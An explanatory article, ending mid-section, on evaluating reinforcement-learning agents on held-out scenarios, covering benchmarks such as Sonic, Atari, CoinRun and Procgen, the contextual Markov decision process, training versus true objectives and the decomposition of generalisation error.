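# Judging learned agents on held-out scenarios: the formal objective and the assumptions behind it

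## Policies, scenarios and why testing on the training scenarios misleads

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Researchers have used it to train agents that play video games, walk in simulated bodies and race drones, and more recently to train language models that carry out multi-step tasks. In held-out evaluation, the experimenter trains an agent on one set of tasks and scores it on tasks it has not met. Most of machine learning has long worked this way, but reinforcement learning adopted the practice late, and for years most published scores came from the same game or simulator in which the agent had trained.

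### One agent in one game level

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark built from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, in which the player runs and jumps through a level, mostly from left to right. About fifteen times a second, the agent receives an observation (the colour image on the screen) and responds with an action (a combination of buttons on the controller). The environment (the game plus the code around it) then returns a reward, a number that is positive when Sonic moves right and negative when he moves left. An episode is one attempt at the level, which ends when Sonic reaches the finish, loses a life or uses up about five minutes. The total reward over the episode is the return, which serves as the agent's score. Reaching the end of any level earns 9,000 points, with a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed.

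Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent has observed so far in the episode to its next action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network to make choices that led to high returns more frequent. A good policy for Sonic cannot simply hold down the right button, because in one stretch of a level called Labyrinth Zone the player must turn back and lose reward. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to make up the lost ground.

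A scenario is one complete instance of a task. In the Sonic benchmark, each of the 58 levels is a scenario with its own layout and starting point. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, allow everything except the set of available actions to change between scenarios. The starting state can differ, as when a simulated walker begins on its feet or flat on the ground. Appearance can also change, including the colours of objects and the camera angle. The dynamics, meaning how the world responds to an action, can vary, as when patients react differently to the same drug. The reward can vary too, as when a self-driving car has a different destination on each journey. Other agents can also change, so a new opponent or team-mate makes a new scenario even when the board and the rules stay the same.

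### Scoring agents where they trained

Much of the older practice goes back to Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), who turned Atari 2600 games into a common test bed in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. To avoid testing on training data, they tuned their methods on five games and judged them on 50 others. One way of processing the screen did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones. Within each game, though, an agent trained for 5,000 episodes and was then scored on 500 more episodes of the same game. The split could therefore show whether a learning method carried over to new games, but not whether a trained policy carried over to new scenarios.

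*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a learning algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and an agent to one rat in a maze. Breeding rats that learn mazes quickly does not guarantee a rat that can run a maze it has never entered. The Atari scores measured only how well each agent played the game it was trained on.

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples such as photographs with captions, researchers set some examples aside, train the program on the rest and count its errors on those set aside. They don't judge it by its score on the training examples, because it could get a perfect score there by storing the answers. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* likens scoring agents in their training environments to testing on the training set, and Nichol and colleagues made the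 same complaint about the field.

Part of the reason for the difference is the source of the data. A supervised learner usually gets a fixed collection of examples, scarce enough that reusing them is an obvious worry. A reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, usually in a simulator that can run indefinitely, so every test episode is new. The agent or its designer can still fit the environment too closely, and no number of new episodes from that environment will reveal it. This problem is easy to overlook because the episodes themselves are not reused.

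### The learner that never learns

*Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) describes a thought experiment about an extreme case of testing on the training scenarios. In Mountain Car, a classic test problem, a car with a weak engine sits in a valley and must rock back and forth until it has the speed to climb out. It loses a point at each step. After years of research, the best policy is well known. Suppose someone submits a "learning algorithm" that stores this policy, follows it from the first episode and never changes it. Experimenters commonly count the reward that a learner collects while it learns, so any genuine learner loses points through its early mistakes and cannot beat the stored policy. The submission would score as a superb learning algorithm even though it cannot learn and would fail on almost any other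 task.

A milder version of this can happen without cheating. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues pointed out that a designer with a simulator of Mountain Car can try any number of learning rates, starting values and ways of describing the state. With each trial, the designer builds more knowledge of the test into the algorithm. A higher score may then reflect better learning or just a closer fit to Mountain Car, and a test on one environment cannot distinguish the two.

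Their remedy was to draw many environments from a distribution and average the scores, so that the designer cannot know which one comes next. A demonstration in the same 2011 paper showed that single-environment tests also undervalue methods that adapt. They compared a learner that works out the range of its sensor readings during learning with one that assumes a fixed range wide enough for every case. Adaptation is worthless on a single task, since the designer can look up the range beforehand. On 100 fresh variants of each of three textbook tasks, with the readings rescaled and distorted, the adaptive learner clearly beat the fixed one and roughly matched a third learner that was given the correct range. They chose the variants to favour adaptation, so the result is a proof of concept for the test and provides little evidence about the learner.

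An algorithm called the Brute works much like the stored policy in the Mountain Car example. Atari games contain no randomness as the emulator runs them, so the same sequence of joystick moves always has the same outcome. The Brute records the sequences it has tried and repeats the best one, with occasional random deviations. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reports that the Brute had outscored the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games. The study then added "sticky actions", which gave the game a one-in-four chance at each step of repeating the previous move instead of the new one. In the game Asterix, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308, while the score of a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the value of each move from the screen image, fell from 3,501 to 3,123.

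Simulated robots showed the same weakness. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, found that the standard tasks started every episode from nearly the same posture, and that the resulting policies worked only close to the path they usually took. A two-legged walker walked well until a small push knocked it over, and then it could not get up. A swimmer could not turn once something had changed its heading. Training from more varied starting states, including some flat on the ground, produced robots that could get up and continue. The usual score did not reveal these failures because the usual test never disturbed the robots.

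More recent systems also fail this way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) edited the memory of running Atari games to make variants that were mostly easier than the originals. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Pong, they made the opponent's paddle stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent. The Pong change hurts agents because they learn to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. Across 15 games with one variant each, even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance on ten. Human players improved greatly on eleven and got noticeably worse only at Ms. Pac-Man.

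The comparison with people somewhat favors the people. Blüml and colleagues picked these variants partly because most agents did badly on them, and the human players could keep learning during their fifteen minutes on each variant, while the agents' policies stayed frozen. The fall in the agents' scores does not depend on that comparison, however, and every type of agent also did worse on a broader set of variants across 17 games.

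Testing an agent in its training environment is appropriate if the agent will only ever work there. Whiteson and colleagues accepted this in 2011, treating specialisation to the conditions one cares about as fitting, and as overfitting only when it harms performance under those conditions. But few people want a Mountain Car policy for its own sake, and readers normally take a benchmark score as evidence of performance beyond that benchmark.

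*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) raises a different objection, that dividing scenarios into training and test sets is itself misleading for agents. An agent's behaviour determines which situations it experiences, so even a familiar game contains states it has never visited. The study proposes testing agents by placing them in such states. This is a fair warning against assuming that a new level is automatically a new experience. It is a reason to add tests inside familiar scenarios, but it does not support scoring agents only along the paths they already know.

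### Testing with and without further training

After setting some scenarios aside for testing, the experimenter has to decide how much the agent may adapt to them. In a zero-shot test, the agent gets no data from the test scenarios beforehand and no further training on them, so its policy stays fixed from one episode to the next. The policy can still respond to what the agent observes, and a policy with memory can use the start of an episode to infer what kind of scenario the agent is in.

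The 2018 Sonic benchmark was more generous because it let the agent keep learning during the test. Nichol and colleagues reserved 11 of the 58 levels for testing, mostly with familiar objects and scenery in new layouts. The agent played each test level for one million timesteps, about 18 hours of game time, and its score was the average return over all episodes in that period. The researchers meant the test to be easier than a zero-shot one but harder than unlimited practice. In the table, PPO and Rainbow are standard learning algorithms, and JERK is a simple script that tries out moves and replays the most successful sequences.

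| Player | Practice on the training levels | Mean score on the test levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 1,489 |
| JERK | none | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | none | 2,749 |
| Rainbow | yes | 2,969 |
| PPO | yes | 3,128 |
| Humans | two hours | 7,438 |

The humans had one hour on each test level. Practice on the training levels doubled PPO's score, so something useful carried over, but it is hard to say how much because the score combines what the agent had already learned with what it learned on the test level. JERK, which ignores the screen, still beat PPO without practice on the training levels, but in a zero-shot test it would have had nothing to replay. Similarly, PPO's zero-shot performance on the test levels barely rose after the first few million timesteps of practice, while its score after fine-tuning, the extra training on each test level, kept improving until about 50 million.

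OpenAI's *Retro Contest* turned the million-step rule into a public competition, and contestants prepared for it. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest results*, the entrant Alexandre Borghi added training levels from other Sonic games and chose settings specifically for fast learning during the fine-tuning period. Optimising for this is sensible if the eventual user can tolerate 18 hours of mistakes. Kirk and colleagues argue that many users cannot, because current algorithms often learn too slowly or too dangerously to train in the real world, and a policy that keeps changing after a safety audit may need another audit. For racing drones, *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports a single policy that flies unseen tracks, in simulation and on real hardware, without track-specific tuning.

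### How held-out testing entered the field

The organisers of the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition scored entries on unpredictable variants of each task; for example, a helicopter had to hover in an unknown wind. Whiteson and colleagues developed the idea in 2009 and 2011, with both open and secret test distributions. Atari research mostly stayed with one game at a time, though it gained partial checks such as the "human starts" of *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which put agents into positions they might not have trained on. *ToyBox* (2018) noted that training, testing and deployment still often shared a single environment. The Sonic benchmark appeared the same year, and *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained agents on some random seeds and tested them on 100 others. *Quantifying Generalization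 in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used the game CoinRun for zero-shot tests on computer-generated levels, and *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the approach to a suite of games, Procgen. *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (2020) trained agents on some of a game's five levels, scored them on all five, and called training without evaluation levels "very deceptive".

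Researchers who train language-model agents also test them on held-out scenarios, and they must decide how much the test should differ from training. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) distinguishes unseen tasks in a familiar environment from unseen environments, where the states, the actions and how the environment responds may all be new. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained in one environment usually improved in the others too, though by less than in the one they trained in, and there were large exceptions. On WebShop, a simulated online store, training on a question-answering task with a search engine raised the score of a seven-billion-parameter model by 18.48 points. Training on BabyAI, a small grid world with written instructions, lowered the WebShop score of a model of the same size from 28.59 to 10.25.

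## The formal objective: average return under the true measure and the training measure

The WebShop scores in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* are averages over many shopping tasks, with eight attempts at each, and a different mix of tasks would give different scores. To state what such a score should estimate, a researcher has to specify which scenarios an agent could face and how often each comes up, which a contextual Markov decision process does.

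### A family of tasks in one model

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a single task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how the state changes, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In the partially observable version, the agent receives an observation that may leave out part of the state, as when a card player cannot see the other hands.

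Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, extended the model to many tasks at once by adding a hidden parameter, the context, which stays fixed while the agent acts and influences both the dynamics and the rewards. Their example is a website that adapts to its visitors. A visitor's age, location and device affect their behaviour but do not change during the visit, and the website has to infer them from that behaviour. Hallak and colleagues considered only a small, known number of contexts. Later researchers dropped that limit, and according to *Before We Adapt* (2026), most work on zero-shot generalisation in reinforcement learning uses some version of the model.

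Kirk and colleagues define a contextual Markov decision process as a list of nine components:

$$\mathcal{M} = \big(S',\ A,\ O,\ R,\ T,\ C,\ \phi,\ p(s' \mid c),\ p(c)\big)$$

The right-hand column of the table gives each component's role in a game from Procgen, the suite of computer-generated games.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a Procgen game |
|---|---|---|
| $S'$ | underlying states: whatever can change during an episode | positions of the player and enemies |
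| $A$ | actions | 15 possible moves |
| $O$ | observations | a small colour image |
| $R$ | reward function | points |
| $T$ | transition rule: the probability of each next state | how the game runs from frame to frame |
| $C$ | set of contexts | the level seeds |
| $\phi$ | observation function, from state and context to observation | the code that draws the screen |
| $p(s' \mid c)$ | distribution of starting states, given the context | the opening layout of the level |
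| $p(c)$ | distribution of contexts | how often each seed comes up |

The complete state is the pair $(s', c)$, and the transition rule must give zero probability to any change in the context $c$ during an episode. The context can alter everything except the set of actions, so each scenario, defined by a fixed $c$, is an ordinary Markov decision process, possibly a partially observable one. The definition doesn't specify whether the agent observes the context. For example, a Procgen agent sees the level but not the seed that generated it, whereas a self-driving car must receive its destination as an input.

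Researchers partly choose what counts as context. A simulator's randomness all comes from a seed, so one could treat every chance event as part of the context and every seed as a separate scenario. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, point out that "memorisation" then has two levels. A policy can fail on new seeds of a single task, or it can handle every seed of that task and fail on a similar one. Kirk and colleagues keep ordinary chance events out of the context because nobody can control them in the real world.

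### The two objectives

With $\theta$ for the context, as Irpan and Song write it, the true objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\big[R_\theta(\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $R_\theta(\pi)$ is its expected return in scenario $\theta$, averaged over chance events in the episode and any random choices the policy makes. The true measure $\mu$ is the probability distribution over scenarios on which the designer wants good performance, and $\theta \sim \mu$ means that $\theta$ is drawn at random from $\mu$. The expected value $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of these returns, weighted by the probability of each scenario. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the same quantity for simulated robots whose mass, sensors or motors vary from one trial to the next.

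A designer can rarely compute $J$, because there are too many scenarios or because the true measure describes the outside world and nobody can write it down. Training therefore uses a finite set of scenarios, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, and maximises the plain average

$$\hat{J}_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\theta_i}(\pi)$$

The hat marks an estimate, $n$ is the number of training scenarios, and the sum is over the policy's expected returns in them. The training measure thus puts weight $1/n$ on each training scenario and none on any other. In Procgen's standard protocol, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels, and the experimenter scores it on the full distribution of levels. Kirk and colleagues define the goal as expected return on the test scenarios, which equals $J$ when the test measure is the true measure.

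Supervised learning has the same pair of averages. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes minimising the "empirical risk" (the average loss on the sample) as a common proxy for minimising the unknown "population risk" (the average loss under the distribution). Losses are minimised and returns are maximised, so results from that field carry over with their signs reversed.

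The equal weights matter when some scenarios are more common than others. If the designer draws training scenarios at random from $\mu$, common scenarios already appear more often, and the plain average is correct. Kirk and colleagues instead weight each chosen scenario by its original probability, rescaled so the weights sum to one. That makes sense for a set picked by hand, but with a random draw it would count the common scenarios' higher probability twice. For Procgen, where every seed has the same probability, both rules give the same weights.

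For any policy fixed before the draw, $\hat{J}_n(\pi)$ is an unbiased estimate of $J(\pi)$, so its errors average to zero across draws. The errors shrink slowly as $n$ grows. Shapiro (2003), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*, notes that one more digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many samples.

Neither property automatically holds for a trained policy, because the policy depends on the training scenarios. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, add that a reinforcement learner generates its own data, so its distribution of episodes changes whenever its policy does. The distribution of scenarios, however, stays fixed, like the distribution of examples in supervised learning, because $\theta$ is drawn before the agent acts. The comparison with supervised learning therefore works better for scenarios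 than for single episodes.

### A lookup table and a sign reader

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely mazes. Each has four exits and a sign showing the one correct exit. The agent gets a return of 1 for leaving by the correct exit and 0 for leaving by any other. The designer picks 100 of the mazes at random for training.

One policy is a lookup table. It holds the right exit for each training maze and picks an exit at random in any other maze. Another policy reads the sign and picks the right exit 95% of the time, in both training mazes and new ones.

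| Policy | 100 training mazes | 900 unseen mazes | All 1,000 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| Sign reader | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The lookup table's true average is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.325$. An algorithm that maximises the training average will choose the table, which scores 0.05 higher than the sign reader in training but 0.625 lower in true average return. Adding training mazes helps only slowly, because the table would have to cover 934 of the 1,000 mazes before its true average exceeded the sign reader's.

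The training average also doesn't distinguish good tables from bad ones. There are $4^{900}$ ways to fill in the other 900 entries, and every resulting table scores 1.0 in training, but only one is correct for every maze. Irpan and Song point out more generally that even when a single policy is best in every scenario, other policies can match it on the training average and do worse on the true average.

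Reading signs works because a sign means the same thing in every maze. Kirk and colleagues' definition does not assume any such shared structure, and they note that one could design families of tasks in which generalisation is impossible without strong prior knowledge of the new scenarios. If the mazes had no signs and the exits were assigned at random, knowing the first 100 exits would not help an agent find the other 900.

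### Mistakes that never happen in training

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map that always identifies the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. It will misread some maps in new zoos, and if it misreads more than 5%, looking through the windows would have worked better. The map contains the right answer for each new zoo, unlike the stored exits in the maze example, but the robot has not seen enough maps to read new ones reliably.

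In another experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A deep Q-network learned to label the training pictures correctly on the first guess, so it got no practice in recovering from mistakes. When it mislabeled a new picture, it repeated the same wrong guess at every step. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with two modified versions. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the remaining labels in order of confidence. All three performed equally well in training, but the modified versions did better on new pictures.

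A sensible policy for unfamiliar scenarios has to allow for its own errors, but doing so doesn't raise the training average once those errors have disappeared from training. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in expected test return can be arbitrarily large. They compare a policy that is optimal for one model of the task consistent with the training data with the policy that is best on average over all such models. In practice, training can also make a policy worse on the true objective. With only 50 training levels of Procgen's Maze game, a PPO agent's test return fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from.

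### Dividing up the shortfall

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true average among those the system could learn, and $\hat{\pi}$ the policy that training actually produces. The shortfall is $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi})$. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, set out a standard way of dividing it in supervised learning. For returns instead of losses, it reads:

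$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - \hat{J}_n(\pi^*)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\hat{J}_n(\pi^*) - \hat{J}_n(\hat{\pi})}_{\text{training difference}} + \underbrace{\hat{J}_n(\hat{\pi}) - J(\hat{\pi})}_{\text{generalisation gap}}$$

The equation is exact, because the added quantities cancel.

The sampling error concerns only the best policy, $\pi^*$. The training scenarios may happen to be harder or easier for $\pi^*$ than usual, but $\pi^*$ does not depend on which scenarios were drawn, so this error is zero on average.

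The training difference is how much better the best policy would do than the trained one on the training scenarios. It is often negative, since training pushes $\hat{\pi}$ towards high scores on those scenarios. It is at most $\hat{J}_n(\tilde{\pi}) - \hat{J}_n(\hat{\pi})$, where $\tilde{\pi}$ is the policy with the highest possible training average. This bound is the optimisation error, the amount by which the trained policy falls short of that maximum. An algorithm that stops too early or gets stuck has a large optimisation error.

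The generalisation gap is the trained policy's average return on the training scenarios minus its average return under the true measure. The expected shortfall is at most the expected optimisation error plus the expected generalisation gap.

The same equation works with any fixed policy in place of $\pi^*$. Comparing the lookup table with the sign reader gives a sampling error of $0.95 - 0.95 = 0$, a training difference of $0.95 - 1.00 = -0.05$ and a generalisation gap of $1.00 - 0.325 = 0.675$. These add up to the lost return of 0.625. The table has no optimisation error, so a better optimiser would not help.

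Reducing one error can increase the other. Chen and colleagues call a learning algorithm stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the losses of the model it produces. A stable algorithm has a small expected gap. They prove that, with a fixed amount of data, the guarantees for stability and optimisation error cannot both be arbitrarily good. The proof is for supervised learning, but the lookup table has the same trade-off. It fits the training mazes perfectly, but if one of them were swapped for another, it would go from certain success on the removed maze to a one-in-four guess.

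### Why the best training average is too high

The best attainable training average is, in expectation, at least as high as the best true average. The argument is short. On any draw of training scenarios, the policy with the highest training average scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ does on that draw. Averaging over all possible draws keeps the inequality, and the average training score of $\pi^*$ is its true score:

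$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi} \hat{J}_n(\pi)\Big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{J}_n(\pi^*)\big] = J(\pi^*) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi)$$

The expectation is over the random choice of training scenarios, so the best training average can still fall below the best true average if a single draw happens to contain hard scenarios.

Bayraksan and Morton (2009), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling*, attribute the optimism to "inside information", since the same cases are used to choose the decision and to score it. In their example, turned into a maximisation, a player picks a stake between −1 and 1, and the payoff is the stake times a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. Every stake has an expected payoff of zero. A player who sees the draws first will stake 1 if their average is positive and −1 if it is negative, and so will always appear to profit. The expected apparent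 profit is about 0.25 per draw with ten draws and 0.08 with 100, although the chosen stake still has an expected payoff of zero on new draws.

Bayraksan and Morton report that this bias never grows, on average, as the sample gets larger. But it may shrink no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ when many different choices are equally good, and Shapiro notes that it can be large when many choices are nearly optimal. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) includes the optimism as a separate term in its breakdown of the shortfall. That term generally reduces the shortfall, so the total is small if the optimisation error and the generalisation gap are both small.

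The size of the generalisation gap depends partly on how many policies the optimiser can choose from. Wang and colleagues give a simple bound for a finite set of policies. With 100 independently drawn mazes and returns between 0 and 1, the training average of one policy fixed in advance lies within 0.14 of its true average with 95% probability. For two policies together, the margin is 0.15. For the set of all $4^{1000}$ possible lookup tables, the formula gives 2.6, which guarantees nothing because two returns between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. A policy chosen from a large set may still generalise well, but this bound cannot guarantee it. A neural network can represent far more policies than the sign reader and the table, so its training average needs to be supported by other evidence, such as a held-out score.

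### New scenarios and new distributions

So far the training scenarios have come from the true measure itself. Irpan and Song call the resulting difference between training average and true average out-of-sample error: the distribution is the same, but the scenarios are new. Out-of-distribution error arises when the scenarios come from a different distribution. If $\nu$ is the distribution that supplied the training scenarios, and $J_\nu$ and $J_\mu$ are the averages under $\nu$ and the true measure $\mu$, then

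$$\hat{J}_n(\hat{\pi}) - J_\mu(\hat{\pi}) = \underbrace{\hat{J}_n(\hat{\pi}) - J_\nu(\hat{\pi})}_{\text{out-of-sample}} + \underbrace{J_\nu(\hat{\pi}) - J_\mu(\hat{\pi})}_{\text{out-of-distribution}}$$

Wang and colleagues use nearly the same division and call the parts intrinsic and external error. Suppose the sign reader moves to a building where the signs are in another language, and its score falls to 0.25. The agent has no out-of-sample error, but its out-of-distribution error is 0.70. Training on more of the original mazes would not help, and testing on a held-out set of those mazes would not reveal the problem.

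Separating the two errors requires deciding what the training distribution is. Wang and colleagues classed the results from the game CoinRun as mostly external error, because training used a limited number of levels and testing used others. Kirk and colleagues treat Procgen's similar design as a test within one distribution, because the same generator makes the 200 training levels and the test levels. The second reading is more useful. Equal weight on 200 levels is a different distribution from equal weight on all of them, but that difference is due to sampling and shrinks as the designer adds levels, whereas a difference caused by changing the generator does not.

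In robotics, training and test scenarios rarely come from the same distribution. Kirk and colleagues describe the move from simulation to reality as a family of tasks in which some contexts are simulated and others are real, and the agent trains only in the simulated ones. Zhao and colleagues argue that a simulation can never match an uncontrolled setting exactly, so some shift is inevitable. In their simulated tests, the algorithm with the highest training return was not the one that performed best under changed conditions. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) includes the shift in the objective, with one distribution of physical properties such as gravity and friction for training and another for evaluation.

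Tests of language-model agents show that shifts vary in size. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, a seven-billion-parameter model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training the same model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, added 65.44 points there but an average of only 3.13 in four other environments. Surface resemblance does not reliably predict the size of a shift. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* reports that training on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban transferred better to SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, than training on the more realistic ALFWorld.

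### Test return or the generalisation gap

An experimenter can judge a policy by its test return or by its generalisation gap, which is the training return minus the test return. If two policies have the same training return, the one with the smaller gap has the higher test return, but this need not be true if their training returns differ. Two more policies for the 1,000 mazes illustrate this. One picks exits at random, and the other uses the lookup table in the 100 training mazes and reads the sign in all the others.

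| Policy | Training return | Return on unseen mazes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sign reader | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Lookup table plus sign reader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Lookup table | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The random policy has no gap because it does equally badly in every maze, and the sign reader has no gap either. The combined policy does at least as well as the sign reader in every maze, but its gap is larger because it has memorised some answers. Ranking policies by the gap alone would therefore put the combined policy below the random policy, which ignores the mazes.

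The choice of test measure also changes the gap. The lookup table's gap is 0.75 on the 900 unseen mazes but 0.675 on all 1,000, because the full set includes the 100 mazes stored in the table. If the test scenarios are easier than the training scenarios, a weak policy can have a negative gap. If training and test rewards are on different scales, the size of the gap may mean very little.

Kirk and colleagues do see a case for using the gap between training and test return as a measure. Benchmark tasks are often very unlike the tasks people eventually want solved, and the scores of reinforcement-learning algorithms can vary greatly with their settings. Someone applying an algorithm to a new problem may therefore care less about its test return on the benchmark than about how closely its training return will predict its performance in use. If algorithm A has a higher test return than algorithm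 B but also a much larger gap, that person might reasonably choose B. This assumes that a small gap on the benchmark will stay small on the new problem, which would itself need testing.

Researchers can also use the gap to develop methods. Since test return equals training return minus the gap, a method can improve test return by raising training return or by narrowing the gap. A method that narrows the gap only by lowering training return leaves test return unchanged. Kirk and colleagues think such a method may still be useful if it combines well with another that raises training return.

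Even so, they recommend test return as the main metric, measured on specific kinds of problem, such as tasks with visual distractions, random dynamics or rare rewards. They argue that "generalisation" covers too many different problems for a single measure of progress. A change that helps an agent ignore irrelevant colours could hurt it in a game where colour matters, and an overall gap would hide the conflict. They would use the gap as a supplement, to break ties between algorithms with very similar test returns and to inform users who need predictable performance more than the highest expected return.

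## Overfitting to the training scenarios

The lookup table for the 1,000 mazes was a hypothetical policy, and a trained neural network need not behave like a lookup table. A network has a limited number of parameters and processes millions of screen images during training, so it might learn the game more easily than it could store the levels. Starting in 2018, researchers tested this by training the same kind of agent on sets of levels of different sizes and comparing its scores on the training levels and on new ones.

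### The CoinRun experiment

OpenAI researchers built the game CoinRun to measure this kind of overfitting and described it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles that kill on contact. The coin is the only reward, so an agent's average return amounts to the share of levels it solves. (Because the coin is always at the far right, an agent can also succeed by learning only to run right, as later tests with a moved coin showed.) A seed determines every detail of a level, so the researchers could generate as many levels as they wanted. They also kept the game simple enough for a standard algorithm to learn a nearly optimal policy for all levels, given enough levels and time, so the game's difficulty cannot explain a poor score on new levels.

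The researchers trained nine agents with the algorithm PPO. Eight had fixed training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new random level in every episode, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million timesteps. The researchers then froze the policies and calculated each score from 10,000 episodes. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets, and they ran it with both a small network with three convolutional layers (layers that detect the same local patterns all over an image) and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for some of the training-set sizes.

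| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the small network solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new ones. With 16,000, the gap between its success rates on training levels and new levels shrank from 32.7 percentage points to 1.7. About a third of that reduction came from a fall in the training success rate, so the reduction overstates how much better the agent became at new levels. At 16,000 levels, the agent still failed about one level in ten whether or not it had trained on it, so most of its remaining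 failures came from not learning the game well rather than from overfitting.

The deeper network did no better than the small one on new levels when both trained on only 100 levels. With 500 training levels, it solved almost ten percentage points more of the new levels, although the two networks' training scores differed by little more than one point. Someone who saw only those training scores would have had almost no reason to choose one network over the other.

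The same paper reports a harder case, in which the agent had to find its way through random mazes between 3 and 25 cells wide. It saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, so it needed memory to search efficiently. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92.1% of them and 68.1% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, it solved 99.2% and 87.5%. The gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes, when it solved 99.1% of both. In CoinRun, the deeper network had nearly closed its gap with 8,000 levels. A training set large enough for one game may thus be far too small for another, even with a similar network and the same learning algorithm.

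### Procgen and levels in a fixed order

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* extended the measurement to the 16 Procgen games, training agents for 200 million timesteps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. In some games the gap was fairly small with 500 training levels, but only because the agents played badly on both kinds of level.

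Another experiment in the paper imitated the usual Atari set-up, where a game presents the same stages in the same order every time. The agent began each episode on the same first level, moved to the next whenever it finished one, and continued until its first failure ended the episode. In most of the games, agents became competent at the first several levels, and their rising scores looked like progress in the game. The researchers then tested the same agents on levels in random order. The scores collapsed, and the researchers concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

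Agents rarely got past the twentieth level of the fixed sequence. They had to finish each level to reach the next, so most of their practice was on the opening levels. A longer sequence would not have made the training meaningfully more varied, because variety depends on how many levels an agent actually plays.

### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In supervised learning, a model's score on its training examples usually falls as the training set grows, because there is more to fit. The small CoinRun network followed this pattern up to 8,000 levels. In many Procgen games, however, the training score rose once the training set passed a certain size. This rise is clear in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder relative of CoinRun in which the agent has to collect several coins scattered over platforms.

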